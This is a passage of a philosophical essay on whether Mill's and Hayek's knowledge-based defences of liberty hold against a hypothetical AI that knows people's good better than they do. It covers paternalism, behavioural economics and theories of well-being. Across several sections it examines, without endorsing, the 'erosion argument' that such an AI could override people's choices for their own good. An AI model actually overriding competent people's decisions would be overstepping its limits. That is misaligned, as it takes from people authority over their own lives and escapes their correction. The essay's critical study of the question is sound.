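# Whether knowledge-based arguments for liberty survive an AI that knows more than people do

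## Defending liberty by what people know

One of the oldest liberal arguments for leaving people free to run their own lives is that rulers, neighbours and experts should not interfere because they know too little to make better choices for people than people make for themselves. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued this way in 1859, and the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek built much of his social theory on a similar idea a century later. A knowledge-based argument for liberty is one whose central premise is that those who would interfere know too little to improve on free choice.

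A premise like that describes present conditions, and an artificial intelligence (AI) far better informed than any human might make it false. Nobody has shown that such a system exists, and nothing guarantees that one would be benevolent. Still, we can ask now which parts of Mill's and Hayek's case would hold if one existed.

### Liberty, paternalism and results

Liberty here means that nobody makes a person act against their own choice in matters that mainly concern that person. This is a version of negative liberty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) defines as the absence of obstacles, barriers or constraints.

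The restriction to matters that mainly concern oneself comes from Mill's *On Liberty*, which marks off conduct that affects only the person ("directly, and in the first instance", since almost anything may affect others eventually) or that affects others only with their free and undeceived consent. Inside that sphere, Mill allowed other people to reason, persuade and entreat, but not to compel. He therefore ruled out override, which means replacing or blocking a person's choice, but not informing or advising them. He meant this for mature adults. He exempted children and, in a passage that reads badly now, whole societies that he thought too backward to improve by discussion, which a despot might rule in order to improve them. On Mill's wording, that second exemption ended once the subjects could learn from persuasion, and a cleverer despot would not restore it.

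Philosophers also speak of positive liberty, which is control over one's own life and the power to realise one's deeper purposes. Isaiah Berlin, who made the distinction between negative and positive liberty famous in 1958, saw a danger in the positive kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who claims to know what another person's rational self wants can describe forcing that person as setting them free. A machine that did know would make the danger worse, because its claim would be true. On the negative definition, overriding a person's choice is a loss of liberty even when it does them good, so one can still ask whether the good was worth the loss.

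Paternalism is interfering with a competent person's choice for that person's own good, and helmet laws for motorcyclists are a stock example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented, and the interferer acts only because they believe the person will be better off. That belief may be wrong, and more knowledge would correct some of these errors more easily than others. If a man jumps from a window because he thinks he will float down, anyone who knows about falling can see that he has a fact wrong. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, the interferer has to know that the man's values are mistaken, and it is not obvious what that knowledge would consist of.

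Consequentialism, in its most familiar form, holds that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Classic utilitarianism, the best-known version, counts pleasure as the only good and pain as the only bad, and calls an act right if and only if it produces the greatest available balance of pleasure over pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that some other versions count freedom itself as a good, and others would maximise the fulfilment of rights. An outcome-only rule is narrower than consequentialism as a whole, because it ranks acts solely by their results and gives rights, consent and dignity no weight of their own. Under such a rule, a person's anger at being overridden counts because anger is unpleasant, but the fact that they refused does not count in itself.

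Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes two objections to paternalism. The first is that permitting it does more harm than good in the long run, which treats freedom as a means to good results. The second is that it violates a right of autonomy whether or not its consequences are bad, which treats freedom as something people are owed. Immanuel Kant held a very pure form of the second view. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), he said that no one may impose their own idea of welfare on other people to make them happy, and he called fatherly government the "greatest conceivable despotism" even under a benevolent ruler. He added that people's notions of happiness conflict and change too much to be a basis for legislation, which sounds like a point about ignorance. But he derived the right from the concept of freedom alone and said that the aim of happiness had nothing to do with it, so he would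 have no reason to change his view if a ruler discovered what makes everybody happy.

Mill and Hayek are harder to classify because each defended liberty on more than one ground. Mill disclaimed any appeal to "abstract right" and rested his case on utility, yet in the same chapter he called a person's independence absolute in matters that concern only that person. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin found two arguments in Mill, one from utility and one from the absolute value of free choice, and held that the utilitarian one can establish only a presumption against interference, not a flat prohibition. Better information can rebut such a presumption. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek called coercion evil because it "eliminates an individual as a thinking and valuing person" and makes them a tool for someone else's ends. That objection would apply even to a coercer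 who knew everything, but most of Hayek's case for liberty depends on people's ignorance.

### What the interferer does not know

A woman might want to leave a salaried job and open a noodle shop, and an office run by people or by a machine might have the power to stop her for her own good.

The office might not know how much she dislikes the job or how hard she would take a failure. Mill's best-judge argument relies on this kind of knowledge, which already exists in one person's mind. He argues that a competent adult is more likely than anyone else to judge correctly what is good for them because, as he later put it in *On Liberty*, they have means of knowledge that no outsider can match.

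Or the office might lack local knowledge, such as which corner is busy after eight, which landlord will bargain, or which supplier is about to retire. Hayek called facts of this kind dispersed knowledge, and in a 1945 essay he used them to explain why central planners fail. Many people hold them in fragments, and nobody holds the whole. *The Constitution of Liberty* also counts habits, skills and tools as knowledge, and much skill is tacit, meaning that its holder can show it in action but cannot fully state it. The argument holds even if the woman judges her own happiness badly, because she and thousands of others, each acting on fragments that the rest lack, together use more knowledge than a planner could collect.

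There are also things that nobody knows. Perhaps nobody will know whether the neighbourhood would take to noodles at midnight, or whether she would enjoy running things, until she tries. Mill called the more personal kind of trial an experiment in living, in which someone tests a way of life, and the idea of the good behind it, by living it. Hayek made a parallel argument about discovery in an extract from his book that the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organisation, reprinted as *The Case for Freedom* (1960). He held that people benefit largely from other people's uses of freedom, and that a liberty used by one person in a million may do more for the majority than any that everyone uses.

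An AI could therefore defeat one of these defences without defeating the others. To defeat the best-judge argument, it would have to know one person's good better than she does, which long records and long conversations might conceivably allow. To defeat the argument from dispersed knowledge, it would have to outdo a whole society of people adjusting to one another as the facts change. The argument from experiments in living concerns knowledge that does not exist yet, and it is not clear that any amount of data about the present would be enough to defeat it.

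### The erosion argument

In *Liberal AI*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) presents Mill and Hayek as emphasising the "epistemic foundations" of freedom of choice, meaning its basis in what choosers know. In reply, the Cosmos Institute's essay *Brave New Nudge* argues that this reading would make the case for freedom depend on the chooser's informational advantage, so the case would weaken if AI erased that advantage.

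1. An outcome-only rule supports liberty only where free choice gives better results than interference.
2. It has supported liberty because interferers knew too little.
3. A sufficiently advanced AI would know enough.
4. Nothing else in the results favours free choice.
5. So the rule would permit the AI to override people's choices.

Neither Sunstein nor the Cosmos Institute essay endorses the conclusion. Sunstein wants "choice engines", AI systems that steer each person towards the option the system rates best for them but leave the other options open. He sees the differences in what people care about as a reason to keep a high degree of choice. The essay in effect rejects premise 4. It argues that choosing exercises the abilities people use to choose, so making many decisions for someone, even excellent ones, can leave them worse at deciding.

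The word "permit" in the conclusion is, if anything, too weak. Under a maximising rule such as classical utilitarianism, the act with the best results is the only right one (ties aside), so leaving the person alone would be wrong wherever overriding their choice produced better results. The argument also applies to each choice separately. An AI might know enough about someone's pension contributions but not nearly enough about their marriage, and the rule would then support overriding only their pension choices.

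Hayek conceded, in a passage that FEE reprinted, that "there would be little case for liberty" if there were omniscient men who could know everything bearing on our present wishes and future wants. He said nearly the same about knowing in advance how people would use their freedom. The concession did little to weaken his argument, because he thought such knowledge impossible. One reason he gave was that individual liberty would itself prevent complete foresight. While people are free to do new things, nobody can know everything they will come to want.

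The one remaining possibility is that taking away people's freedom might make them predictable, but only in the lives they lead under control. Premise 1 requires comparing those lives with the ones they would have led if they were free.

Hayek wrote that there would be "little" case for liberty if people were omniscient, which still leaves some case, and his objection to turning people into tools may be part of it. The economist David Henderson, writing on Econlib (2017), thought Hayek had conceded too much, since a government that knows what people want may still not give it to them.

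Premise 1 follows from the definition of the rule. Premises 2 and 3 need a separate test for each of the knowledge-based defences. The sections on the best judge and on what an AI would have to know about a person's good cover the defences that concern a single life, and those on dispersed knowledge and on experiments in living cover the defences that concern a society. Premise 4 is open to question because superior knowledge may be a reason to advise rather than to command, which the section on advice and command discusses, and because a machine that nobody can check may do harm however much it knows, which the section on who could check a better-informed machine discusses. The section on outcome-only rules covers whether the conclusion follows.

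### Omniscience and merely knowing more

Hayek's concession was about omniscience. Premise 3 requires only that the AI know enough, and an AI could know far more than any human without knowing everything.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argued that even a system with unlimited cognitive ability would be unable to predict much of the future, because it would still have to obey the laws of physics. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurement grows exponentially. If the error begins at size δ and ruins the forecast on reaching size Δ, the forecast lasts for a time proportional to ln(Δ/δ), so better instruments extend it only logarithmically. After about ten days, weather simulations do worse than historical averages for the place. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, an essay that doubts how much this matters, reports that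 uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold at each collision with a disk. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by a little over four collisions.

It is an open question whether people resemble pinballs in this respect, as Heninger and Johnson acknowledge. They report that single neurons and small networks of them behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable.

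One good reply, from a commenter discussing *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, is that a well-aligned AI would produce plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things. Ordinary paternalism already works like this. The legislators who passed helmet laws did not know who would crash, but knowing something about crash rates was enough. So the limits on prediction protect only those free choices whose value depends on particulars that no one can foresee.

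Being intelligent is also different from having information. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* observes that present systems do not always have the data they need, even when they have plenty they don't need, and that some of the data is corrupt. In the text FEE reprinted, Hayek wrote that the difference between what the wisest and the most ignorant individual can deliberately use is insignificant compared with all the knowledge a civilisation continually uses. An AI could far surpass the wisest person and still have only a small share of that knowledge.

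An AI with only a small share of this knowledge might still defeat the best-judge argument, because it has only to judge better than the chooser. But unlike an omniscient AI, it would sometimes override people who were right. Suppose, for illustration, that a choice has two options, that the AI picks the better one 90 per cent of the time and the person 70 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 34 cases out of 100: 27 in which the AI is right and 7 in which the person is. The AI overrides the person only when they disagree, so about one override in five would be a mistake, twice the AI's overall error rate.

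Those odds might well be acceptable under a rule that considers only outcomes, but only after accounting for how bad the mistaken fifth are and whether asking the person would have prevented some of them. A less informed person can still know something that the AI does not. An omniscient overrider would make no such mistakes and would learn nothing by asking, so much of premise 4 would follow from premise 3. If the AI merely knows more than the person, premise 4 needs a separate argument.

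## The claim that each person is the best judge of their own good

Mill makes the best-judge argument in chapter IV of *On Liberty*. He says that people care more about their own well-being than anyone else does, except perhaps those strongly attached to them, and that society's interest in any one individual is "fractional, and altogether indirect". The most ordinary man or woman also has far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else could have. Anyone who overrules them must therefore rely on general presumptions about what is good for people. Those presumptions may be false, and even true ones are "as likely as not" to be misapplied by someone who sees the case only from outside.

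Suppose the office wants to stop the woman from opening her noodle shop because it presumes that most new restaurants fail. That presumption might be out of date. Or it might be accurate in general but a poor guide to her case, because she has savings, or because she would rather fail at this than stay where she is.

Later in the chapter, Mill says the strongest argument against public interference with purely personal conduct is that, when the public does interfere, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". A majority that makes rules about people's duties to one another is at least judging its own interests, but its rules about private conduct are some people's opinion of what is good for others. Often it ignores the good of those others and condemns whatever it would dislike doing itself. His examples include a Muslim majority that forbids everyone to eat pork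 and Puritans who suppress music, dancing and the theatre.

Mill also considers the objection that experience has condemned some ways of living, such as drunkenness and gambling, throughout history, so society should not let each generation repeat the same mistakes. He grants that it is easy to imagine an ideal public that forbids only what universal experience has condemned and leaves all uncertain matters alone, but he asks where anyone has ever seen such a public. This is a fair reply about publics, but it would not apply to a machine that did keep within that limit.

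### Caring and knowing

Mill claims both that each person cares most about their own good and that each person knows their own feelings and circumstances best. He presents these claims together, probably because people usually attend most closely to what they care about most. But the claims are separate, and he qualifies only the first. A devoted parent or spouse may care about someone's good as much as that person does, yet Mill makes no exception for them in his claim about knowledge.

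More information could make the claim about knowledge false without affecting the claim about motive. A company might know a customer's habits better than she does and use that knowledge to sell her things she will regret buying. So the erosion argument works only if the AI both knows a person's good and aims at it. Even strong evidence that a system knows someone's good is not evidence that the system is trying to bring it about.

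### Mill's exceptions

Mill exempts children because he means his doctrine only for people "in the maturity of their faculties". For cases of danger he also excludes anyone who is delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. The best-judge argument therefore depends on competence, but Mill treats competence as a threshold. He thought many adults foolish but did not propose that wise ones should run their private lives. An adult who meets the threshold still meets it when an AI knows far more. If competence were only a matter of comparison, that adult would be to the AI as a child is to a parent, and the exemption for children would extend to adults. But the argument of chapter IV compares what the person knows with what outsiders know, so Mill needs some other reason for treating competence as a threshold.

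His second exception concerns an unsafe bridge. An official sees someone about to cross, knows that the bridge is unsafe, and has no time to warn them. Mill lets the official seize the person and turn them back, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the person does not desire to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the official may only give a warning, since nobody but the person can judge whether their reason for crossing is worth the risk. (In the same spirit he lets the law require a warning label on poisons, on the ground that no buyer can wish not to know, but he objects to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale.)

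Mill thus accepts that an outsider may know more than the chooser about bridges and poisons, but the outsider does not know how much a risk is worth to the chooser. A well-informed AI would turn many risks into near certainties, which would bring more cases under the exception. But it would usually have time to give a warning, and Mill allows force only when there is no time to warn.

The last exception is a contract to sell oneself into slavery, which Mill thinks the law should treat as void. His explanation is his clearest account of how the best-judge argument works. A person's voluntary choice, he says, is evidence that what they choose is desirable to them, or at least endurable. A worker who stays in a job she could leave renews that evidence every day, but a slave's staying is no evidence that slavery suits him, because he cannot leave.

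If people's choices matter because they are evidence of what is good for them, better evidence can outweigh those choices, and an AI with years of records about someone might have it. The argument also protects irreversible choices less well than reversible ones. But if the AI regularly overrides someone, that person stops making the choices that would show whether its picture of them is still correct.

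### A rule for interfering

Mill's phrases "the odds are" and "as likely as not" describe how interference turns out over many cases. He does not claim that people are always right. One could accept that the woman is wrong about the noodle shop and still think it bad policy to let an office overrule people like her. A numerical example helps show when a rule that considers only outcomes would favour interference.

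Suppose that a good choice is worth 100 to the chooser and a bad one is worth nothing. The chooser picks rightly 80 per cent of the time, an official who uses averages 70 per cent, and a well-informed AI 95 per cent. (Whether any AI could reach 95 per cent is a question for the next section.) Interference itself costs 5, whoever does it, because people resent it and enforcing it takes effort. If *p* is the chooser's accuracy and *q* is the interferer's, the rule is to interfere only if

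(*q* − *p*) × 100 > 5.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Expected value | Cost of interference | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser | 80% | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Official | 70% | 70 | 5 | 65 |
| AI | 95% | 95 | 5 | 90 |

So the rule allows the AI to interfere but not the official. An interferer has to be right more than 85 per cent of the time, so being slightly better than the chooser isn't enough. The stakes matter too. If a good choice were worth only 30, the AI's extra accuracy would be worth 4.5, less than the cost of using it, and the AI would not be allowed to interfere.

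A person's average accuracy can hide large differences between her choices. Suppose she is right 92 per cent of the time in three quarters of them and 44 per cent of the time in the rest, an average of 80. An official who is right 70 per cent of the time everywhere does worse overall. But if he could identify the weak quarter and interfere only there, the average result would rise from 80 to about 85, even after subtracting 5 points wherever he interferes. Mill's policy therefore depends partly on officials being unable to identify the choices people tend to get wrong. The AI would also do best by interfering only in the weak quarter, because elsewhere it would gain 3 points from better judgment and lose 5 by interfering.

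Much also depends on setting the harm of interference at 5. In the example, the chooser's mistakes do her 20 units of harm on average. Mill says that the errors a person is likely to make against advice and warning are "far outweighed by the evil" of letting others constrain them for their own good. If that evil is greater than 20, even an AI that is never wrong may not interfere. If Mill means that the people who constrain others usually choose badly, the accuracy figures already include this, and it would be a mistake to count it again. If he means something else, such as what people lose when they stop exercising their own judgement, a better-informed interferer might do just as much harm.

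### Can a claim about competence support an absolute ban?

Mill calls a person's independence absolute, which is odd for a utilitarian. Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, thinks the best-judge argument explains why he does. Mill also argues that freedom educates people and helps societies improve, but Turner holds that such arguments can support only a presumption against interference. On Turner's reading, the ban on interference is absolute because Mill believed that a rational adult is always more likely than anyone else to decide well about their own good. If so, it never makes sense to hand the decision to somebody else, even though the adult will sometimes be wrong.

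Turner supports this reading with two parallel cases in which Mill derived an absolute rule from a claim about who knows more. Mill wanted local authorities to manage all purely local business because central government lacks detailed knowledge of local people and things. In a letter of 1865, he said that no country should interfere in the internal affairs of another civilised country because, even with the best intentions, it has "no chance of properly understanding" them.

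The same habit of thought made Mill something of an elitist. He proposed extra votes for educated people and a small expert commission to draft laws, and in 1832 he objected to "setting a less wisdom to dictate to a greater". If authority over a question belongs to whoever is most competent to decide it, the principle that gives the woman authority over her own life would give it to a more competent AI instead. Turner explains that Mill set one limit on this in politics. He wanted the people to keep ultimate control over their better-qualified governors, because an unaccountable governing class will serve its own interests. That worry is about motive, and it would apply to a machine that knew more than any governor.

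Turner calls the claim that people are always the best judges of their own good contentious, "to say the least". He thinks that, in light of modern psychology, Mill could accept that this claim does not support an absolute ban and still keep his arguments about education and progress.

Riley (2024), in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, thinks Mill's ban rests on a moral right, which includes permission to choose badly, and not on the claim that each person is the best judge of their own good. Mill knew that people make foolish and even contemptible choices, so according to Riley he cannot have believed that they always judge better than others would. Mill did write that a person's own way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", and not because it is best in itself.

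Riley reconciles this right with utilitarianism by counting the liberty of choosing as part of the outcome. He also attributes to Mill the view that the pleasure of justice, including the security of having rights, is infinitely more valuable than any pleasure that conflicts with it. No amount of ordinary benefit from interfering could then make up for violating the right, however much the interferer knew. That completely protects liberty from a better-informed AI, but only by giving up the outcome-only rule, since the right now has weight of its own. It also depends on an infinite difference in value between pleasures, which many readers will find harder to believe than anything in chapter IV.

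Riley's evidence does not quite refute Turner, because even a foolish person may judge their own life better than strangers would, and Turner needs only that comparative claim. But in an earlier paper that Riley quotes, Turner concedes that other people sometimes judge an ordinary adult's good better than that adult does, and thinks Mill should have seen this. If he is right, the claim about competence could not support an absolute ban even without AI, though it could still support a strong presumption.

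In other work, Riley has defended a more modest version, the "provisional epistemic argument". On this version, a competent person may be imprudent, but nobody else can judge better what is good for her by her own standards. Others should leave her free to act on that judgement, provided she has the readily available public information, which they may have to supply. This version is harder to refute by appeal to an AI that knows more. If the AI merely has more facts, the natural response is to tell her those facts. The question is then whether the AI still judges better than she does what would serve her own aims. It might, but knowing more about restaurants would not be enough to show that.

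### The challenge from behavioural economics

Economists and psychologists cast doubt on the best-judge argument well before AI became part of the discussion. Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* lists some of the errors they study: people give too much weight to the present, stick with the arrangements they already have, and are unrealistically optimistic. Optimism bears directly on Mill's premise. Sunstein argued in The New York Review of Books that outsiders may know the probabilities much better than the person choosing.

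Mill had already allowed for outsiders who know more than the person choosing, in his example of someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. The harder challenge is that people may keep choosing badly after being warned. Sunstein divides the responses into three camps.

Coercive paternalists think the findings justify mandates and bans. Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, argues that people's choices so often undercut their own goals that government could often advance those goals better by stopping them. HotAir's *It's for your own good* (2013) describes her objection that Mill failed to separate ends from means. Most people know they want a long and healthy life but can be wrong about how to get it, so Conly would reduce the portion sizes of many popular foods. She also wants a cost-benefit test, much like the rule in the example above.

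Libertarian paternalists, among them Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, prefer nudges, such as warnings, reminders and automatic enrolment in a pension plan that people can leave. They aim to make people better off, as judged by those people themselves, and they compare a nudge to satellite navigation, which suggests a route that the driver may ignore. Someone who rejects a nudge may have a good reason. Coercive paternalists call this approach timid and ask why people who have been shown to make serious mistakes should be left free to make them. Sunstein does accept some mandates, including seat-belt laws.

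Antipaternalists would at most help people become better at choosing, for instance by teaching them statistics or how to manage money. Their best reply to the other camps challenges the claim that outsiders have found a mistake at all. People want many things, and someone who eats a lot of brownies may be neglecting their health, or they may like brownies and think them worth it. An official can't know that a smaller portion would serve their goals better without knowing how they weigh pleasure now against health later. Conly's distinction between ends and means doesn't remove this difficulty, because how much of one end to give up for another is not a question about means. Mill had this kind of trade-off in mind when he said that only the traveller can judge whether crossing a risky bridge is worth it.

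Antipaternalists also point out that officials make mistakes, often know too little, and may have bad motives or give way to powerful private interests. In the example, behavioural economics can lower the chooser's 80 per cent, but it does not raise the official's 70. The chooser would have to be right less than 65 per cent of the time before the official could interfere. An AI could change that by being more accurate than the official. Greater accuracy would not address the worry about motives, and it would address the point about brownies only if it extended to how people weigh the things they want.

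Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, judges coercion, nudges and leaving people alone by their effects on welfare, and concludes that each can be right in different conditions. The case for coercion is stronger when all or most choosers make mistakes. Nudges often do better than coercion when choosers differ, and leaving people alone makes a great deal of sense when they differ, know enough and are free from bias. The point about differences is the same as Mill's point about general presumptions, that one rule will not suit everybody. But that is an objection to uniform rules, and an AI could in principle make a different decision for each person. Anyone who defends free choice on the grounds that human tastes vary would then have to show that the AI could not learn those tastes.

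### How people treat ignorant choosers

In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) ran two experiments to test whether people grant more freedom to those who know more. A "Chooser" had to pick either a sure sum of money or a lottery. A "Choice Architect", who had no money at stake, could let the Chooser decide or impose one of the options. In the first experiment, the architect knew the lottery's exact odds, while the Chooser saw only sample draws, the number of which Grossmann varied. In the second, larger experiment, Grossmann also told some architects which option the Chooser preferred, and let architects decide what information to send.

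In the model behind the experiments, freedom has value only as a means. An architect values an option *z* at φ*U*(*z*) + (1 − φ)*V*(*z*), where *U* is how well it fits the architect's own preference, *V* is how well it fits the Chooser's, and φ is the weight the architect gives to their own. Grossmann reads Mill as requiring φ to be zero. In that case, each mistake by a Chooser makes freedom less valuable, so an architect who would leave informed people alone may reasonably interfere with ignorant ones. But an architect with φ above one half gains when Choosers mistakenly pick the option the architect likes, and so has a reason to keep them ignorant.

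The rate at which architects intervened fell by more than 60 per cent when Choosers were fully informed, and only a small minority intervened regardless of what the Chooser knew. Architects disproportionately wanted Choosers to make informed decisions, and those who withheld information were more likely to intervene.

The choices architects imposed fit Mill's premise less well. Architects who knew which option the Chooser preferred used that knowledge, but gave similar weight to their own preference. They also favoured the safe option. When the architect and the Chooser both preferred the sure sum, the architect imposed it in 79.6 per cent of cases, but when both preferred the lottery, the architect imposed the lottery in only 52.2 per cent. Grossmann suggests that what architects think one ought to impose on other people differs from what they would choose for themselves.

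These results come from small choices about money, and they describe how people intervene without establishing when they should. They do give some support to Mill's point about motive. The architects who knew what the Chooser wanted had the knowledge that the best-judge argument says outsiders lack, yet they still gave their own preferences about as much weight as the Chooser's.

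## What an AI would have to know to know a person's good

Once the architects in Grossmann's experiments knew which option the Chooser preferred, they had little left to find out. Most choices that matter are harder to know about. When the numerical example above gave a well-informed AI an accuracy of 95 per cent, it left open what the AI was accurate about. There are at least five possibilities:

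- facts about means, such as which shops on a street make money
- what the person will choose
- what she would choose if she were informed
- what a life is like from the inside
- what is in fact good for her

An AI can predict the result of a choice without knowing whether the person will make it. Suppose a woman wants to leave her job and open a noodle shop. An AI that has read every lease and set of accounts in the city correctly forecasts that the shop will survive but pay her 60 per cent of her present salary. The AI may still not know whether she will sign the lease, since people often go into businesses that pay badly.

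Suppose the AI also has ten years of her messages and correctly predicts that she will sign. It may get this right because it knows about her mistakes, such as her belief that she will have her evenings free. To know what she would choose if she were informed, it has to work out how she would react on learning that the shop must stay open until midnight. Messages she wrote while believing otherwise may be poor evidence of that.

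Now suppose the AI is also right that she would sign even after reading everything. She would still be deciding from descriptions. She has never got up at five to make stock or had a regular customer bring his children in to meet her, and a description may not convey what either would be like for her. Even if the AI could reproduce how both lives would feel to her, hour by hour, it would still have to judge whether a tiring life that she is proud of is better for her than a comfortable one that bores her.

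Knowing what is good for someone does not guarantee other kinds of knowledge about them either. A doctor can know that a patient would be better off not smoking without knowing whether the patient will stop.

### What each theory of well-being requires

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good for the person living it, and an AI would need different knowledge depending on which of them is right.

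On the hedonist view, as Sumner (1996) puts it, a life goes well for a person if and only if they experience it, or its main ingredients, as agreeable or satisfying. Jeremy Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick all held some version of this. The AI would need to forecast feelings and weigh different kinds of feelings against each other. The woman knows best how she feels today, but she has no special access to how she will feel in three years. The experience of people who have already moved from offices to kitchens may be better evidence about that than her imagination. So hedonism mostly gives her authority because she is well placed to know how she feels, and someone who knew better could take her place. The exception is that if an experience is pleasant because she likes having it, her liking it settles whether it is pleasant at that moment, and no instrument could correct her. But this protects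 only her reports about the present, not her plans.

Hawkins notes in *Well-Being* (2015) that most philosophers assume well-being depends on more than how things feel. Familiar cases include a spouse whose happiness depends on trusting a partner who deceives her, and a woman who dies falsely believing that an important project of hers has succeeded. An AI that had only a perfect record of their feelings would find nothing wrong. It might also go wrong by judging a life by the sum of its good moments. David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that the value of a stretch of life depends on the order and structure of its events. A life that starts in deprivation and improves can be better than one that starts well and declines, even if the two contain equally good moments.

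On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, regardless of how they feel. The deceived spouse is badly off because she wants a faithful partner and doesn't have one. An AI might know that her partner is unfaithful when she does not, but it would also have to know what she wants and which of her wants count. Adding up her satisfied wishes can rank two lives differently from asking which whole life she would prefer, because she might prefer a life in which fewer of her wishes come true.

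A desire theory gives her a stronger kind of authority than hedonism does. Something is good for her because she wants it for its own sake, so no one can discover by learning more that it was never part of her good. She can still be wrong about whether she will get it, and about what she wants. Signing a lease, for example, is only evidence that she wants to run a shop.

On an objective-list theory, things such as friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The AI would have to know what belongs on the list and how to weigh its items against each other, and it could not learn this from any amount of data about the woman. She would have no special authority on these questions either, except that many lists include directing one's own life, which nobody can do for her.

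*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) combines an objective minimum with the person's own aims. It builds on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which looks at what people are able to do and be. In its model, everyone has a claim to function above a threshold in several separate areas of life, and an AI system gives someone a meaningful benefit by helping them advance their own life plan. The paper rejects putting every part of a life on a single scale of utility. An AI that followed this model could know far more than the woman about how to carry out her plan, but she would still make and revise the plan herself.

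### Detecting a good and helping to settle it

A person can have authority about her own good because she is well placed to detect it, or because her attitudes and choices help make it what it is. The philosopher David Enoch (2005) illustrates the difference with a watch, in a passage a reader quotes in the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, an essay by Gwern. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, even with a flat battery.

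When Mill counts a person's choice as evidence of what is good for her, someone with better evidence could ignore it. But if her choosing partly determines what is good for her, an AI that chooses in her place changes the good it is supposed to identify.

Suppose the noodle shop and a transfer to her firm's Lisbon office would suit her equally well. She picks the shop, and over the next year she arranges her savings, friendships and hopes around it. Its success now matters to her good in a way it did not before. An AI might have predicted all this, but if it had assigned her the shop, she might never have made the same commitment, and the results would then have been worse. People also grow attached to things they never chose, so how much depends on choosing is partly an empirical question. A person's authority to make something good for herself by choosing it has limits, since choosing to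 smoke does not make smoking good for anyone. That authority is greatest where the options are close in value or hard to compare, and more information does not reduce it in those cases.

### Full-information accounts

People sometimes want things out of ignorance, which is a problem for philosophers who think that a person's good depends on her desires. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 counting only the desires that would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In Peter Railton's 1986 refinement, a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she looked at her actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The phrase "want herself to want" is necessary because a fully informed woman would have no use for a course in restaurant accounts, but she would want her uninformed self to take one.

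Part of the appeal, as Loeb (1995) explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, is that a person's good then depends on something in that person, which makes it less puzzling why she should care about it. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* similarly describes the underlying intuition that the standards by which we judge someone's life should not be completely alien to her own aims.

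These accounts seem to suit the erosion argument well because they turn a person's good into a fact about what one hypothetical person would want, which an AI might be able to work out. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post about using such theories to guide an AI, sketches a procedure that starts with an accurate model of how the person decides, adds the AI's knowledge, and lets the model deliberate for longer than the person could.

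Enoch's watch example raises a problem for this view. If the woman's desires detect a good that exists independently of them, improving her information makes sense, but then the good does not depend on her desires after all. If her desires create the good, it is unclear why the desires she would have under ideal conditions should count for more than her actual ones.

Several critics think the fully informed person could not exist, or could not give a usable answer. Velleman pointed out in 1988 that the same facts move people differently when presented in different words and images, and that the facts do not determine which presentation is correct. "Fully informed" might then describe many conditions, each with its own desires.

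Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. The informed self has to learn what each possible life is like, and Gwern's reconstruction of the argument describes three ways she might do it. She might rely on reports, but some experiences contain information that she can get only by having them. She might live the lives one after another, but then she would carry memories that the person living each life would not have. For example, she could not fall in love for the first time if she remembered doing so in an earlier life. Or she might forget each life before starting the next, but then her verdicts, each made from inside one life, might disagree. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further worry that the limitations these accounts remove are a large part of what enables us to value things as we do.

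*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) raises two objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. One is that a person's informed self may care about things the actual person does not. For example, a woman who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy to see how much it hurts them. Her informed self must have that empathy to know all the facts, but the actual woman may then have no reason to care what this more sensitive person wants for her.

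Rosati's other objection is that the adviser would have no standpoint from which to compare lives. Someone choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream keeps the same tastes either way, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to have. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality with which to prefer either.

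L. A. Paul makes a related point about actual choosers in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Her best-known example is having a first child, which teaches parents something they could not have learned in any other way and can change what they care about most. Someone who has never had a child therefore cannot work out the value of parenthood by imagining it, and testimony from parents helps less than one would hope because they have already changed. Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover who they would become.

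Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a case in which even perfect foresight would not help. Someone knows that if she marries, she will wish she were single, and that if she stays single, she will wish she had married. She has full information about her preferences, but they do not give her a fixed standard for ranking the two lives.

### Would an AI escape these objections?

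An AI could avoid the problems that come from having one mind live many lives in sequence. With a good enough model of the woman, it could run a fresh copy through each life, so that no copy was jaded by the other lives. (A good enough copy might have a welfare of its own, which is a reason for caution.) The AI would also not need to appreciate each life itself, only to know how she would respond to it.

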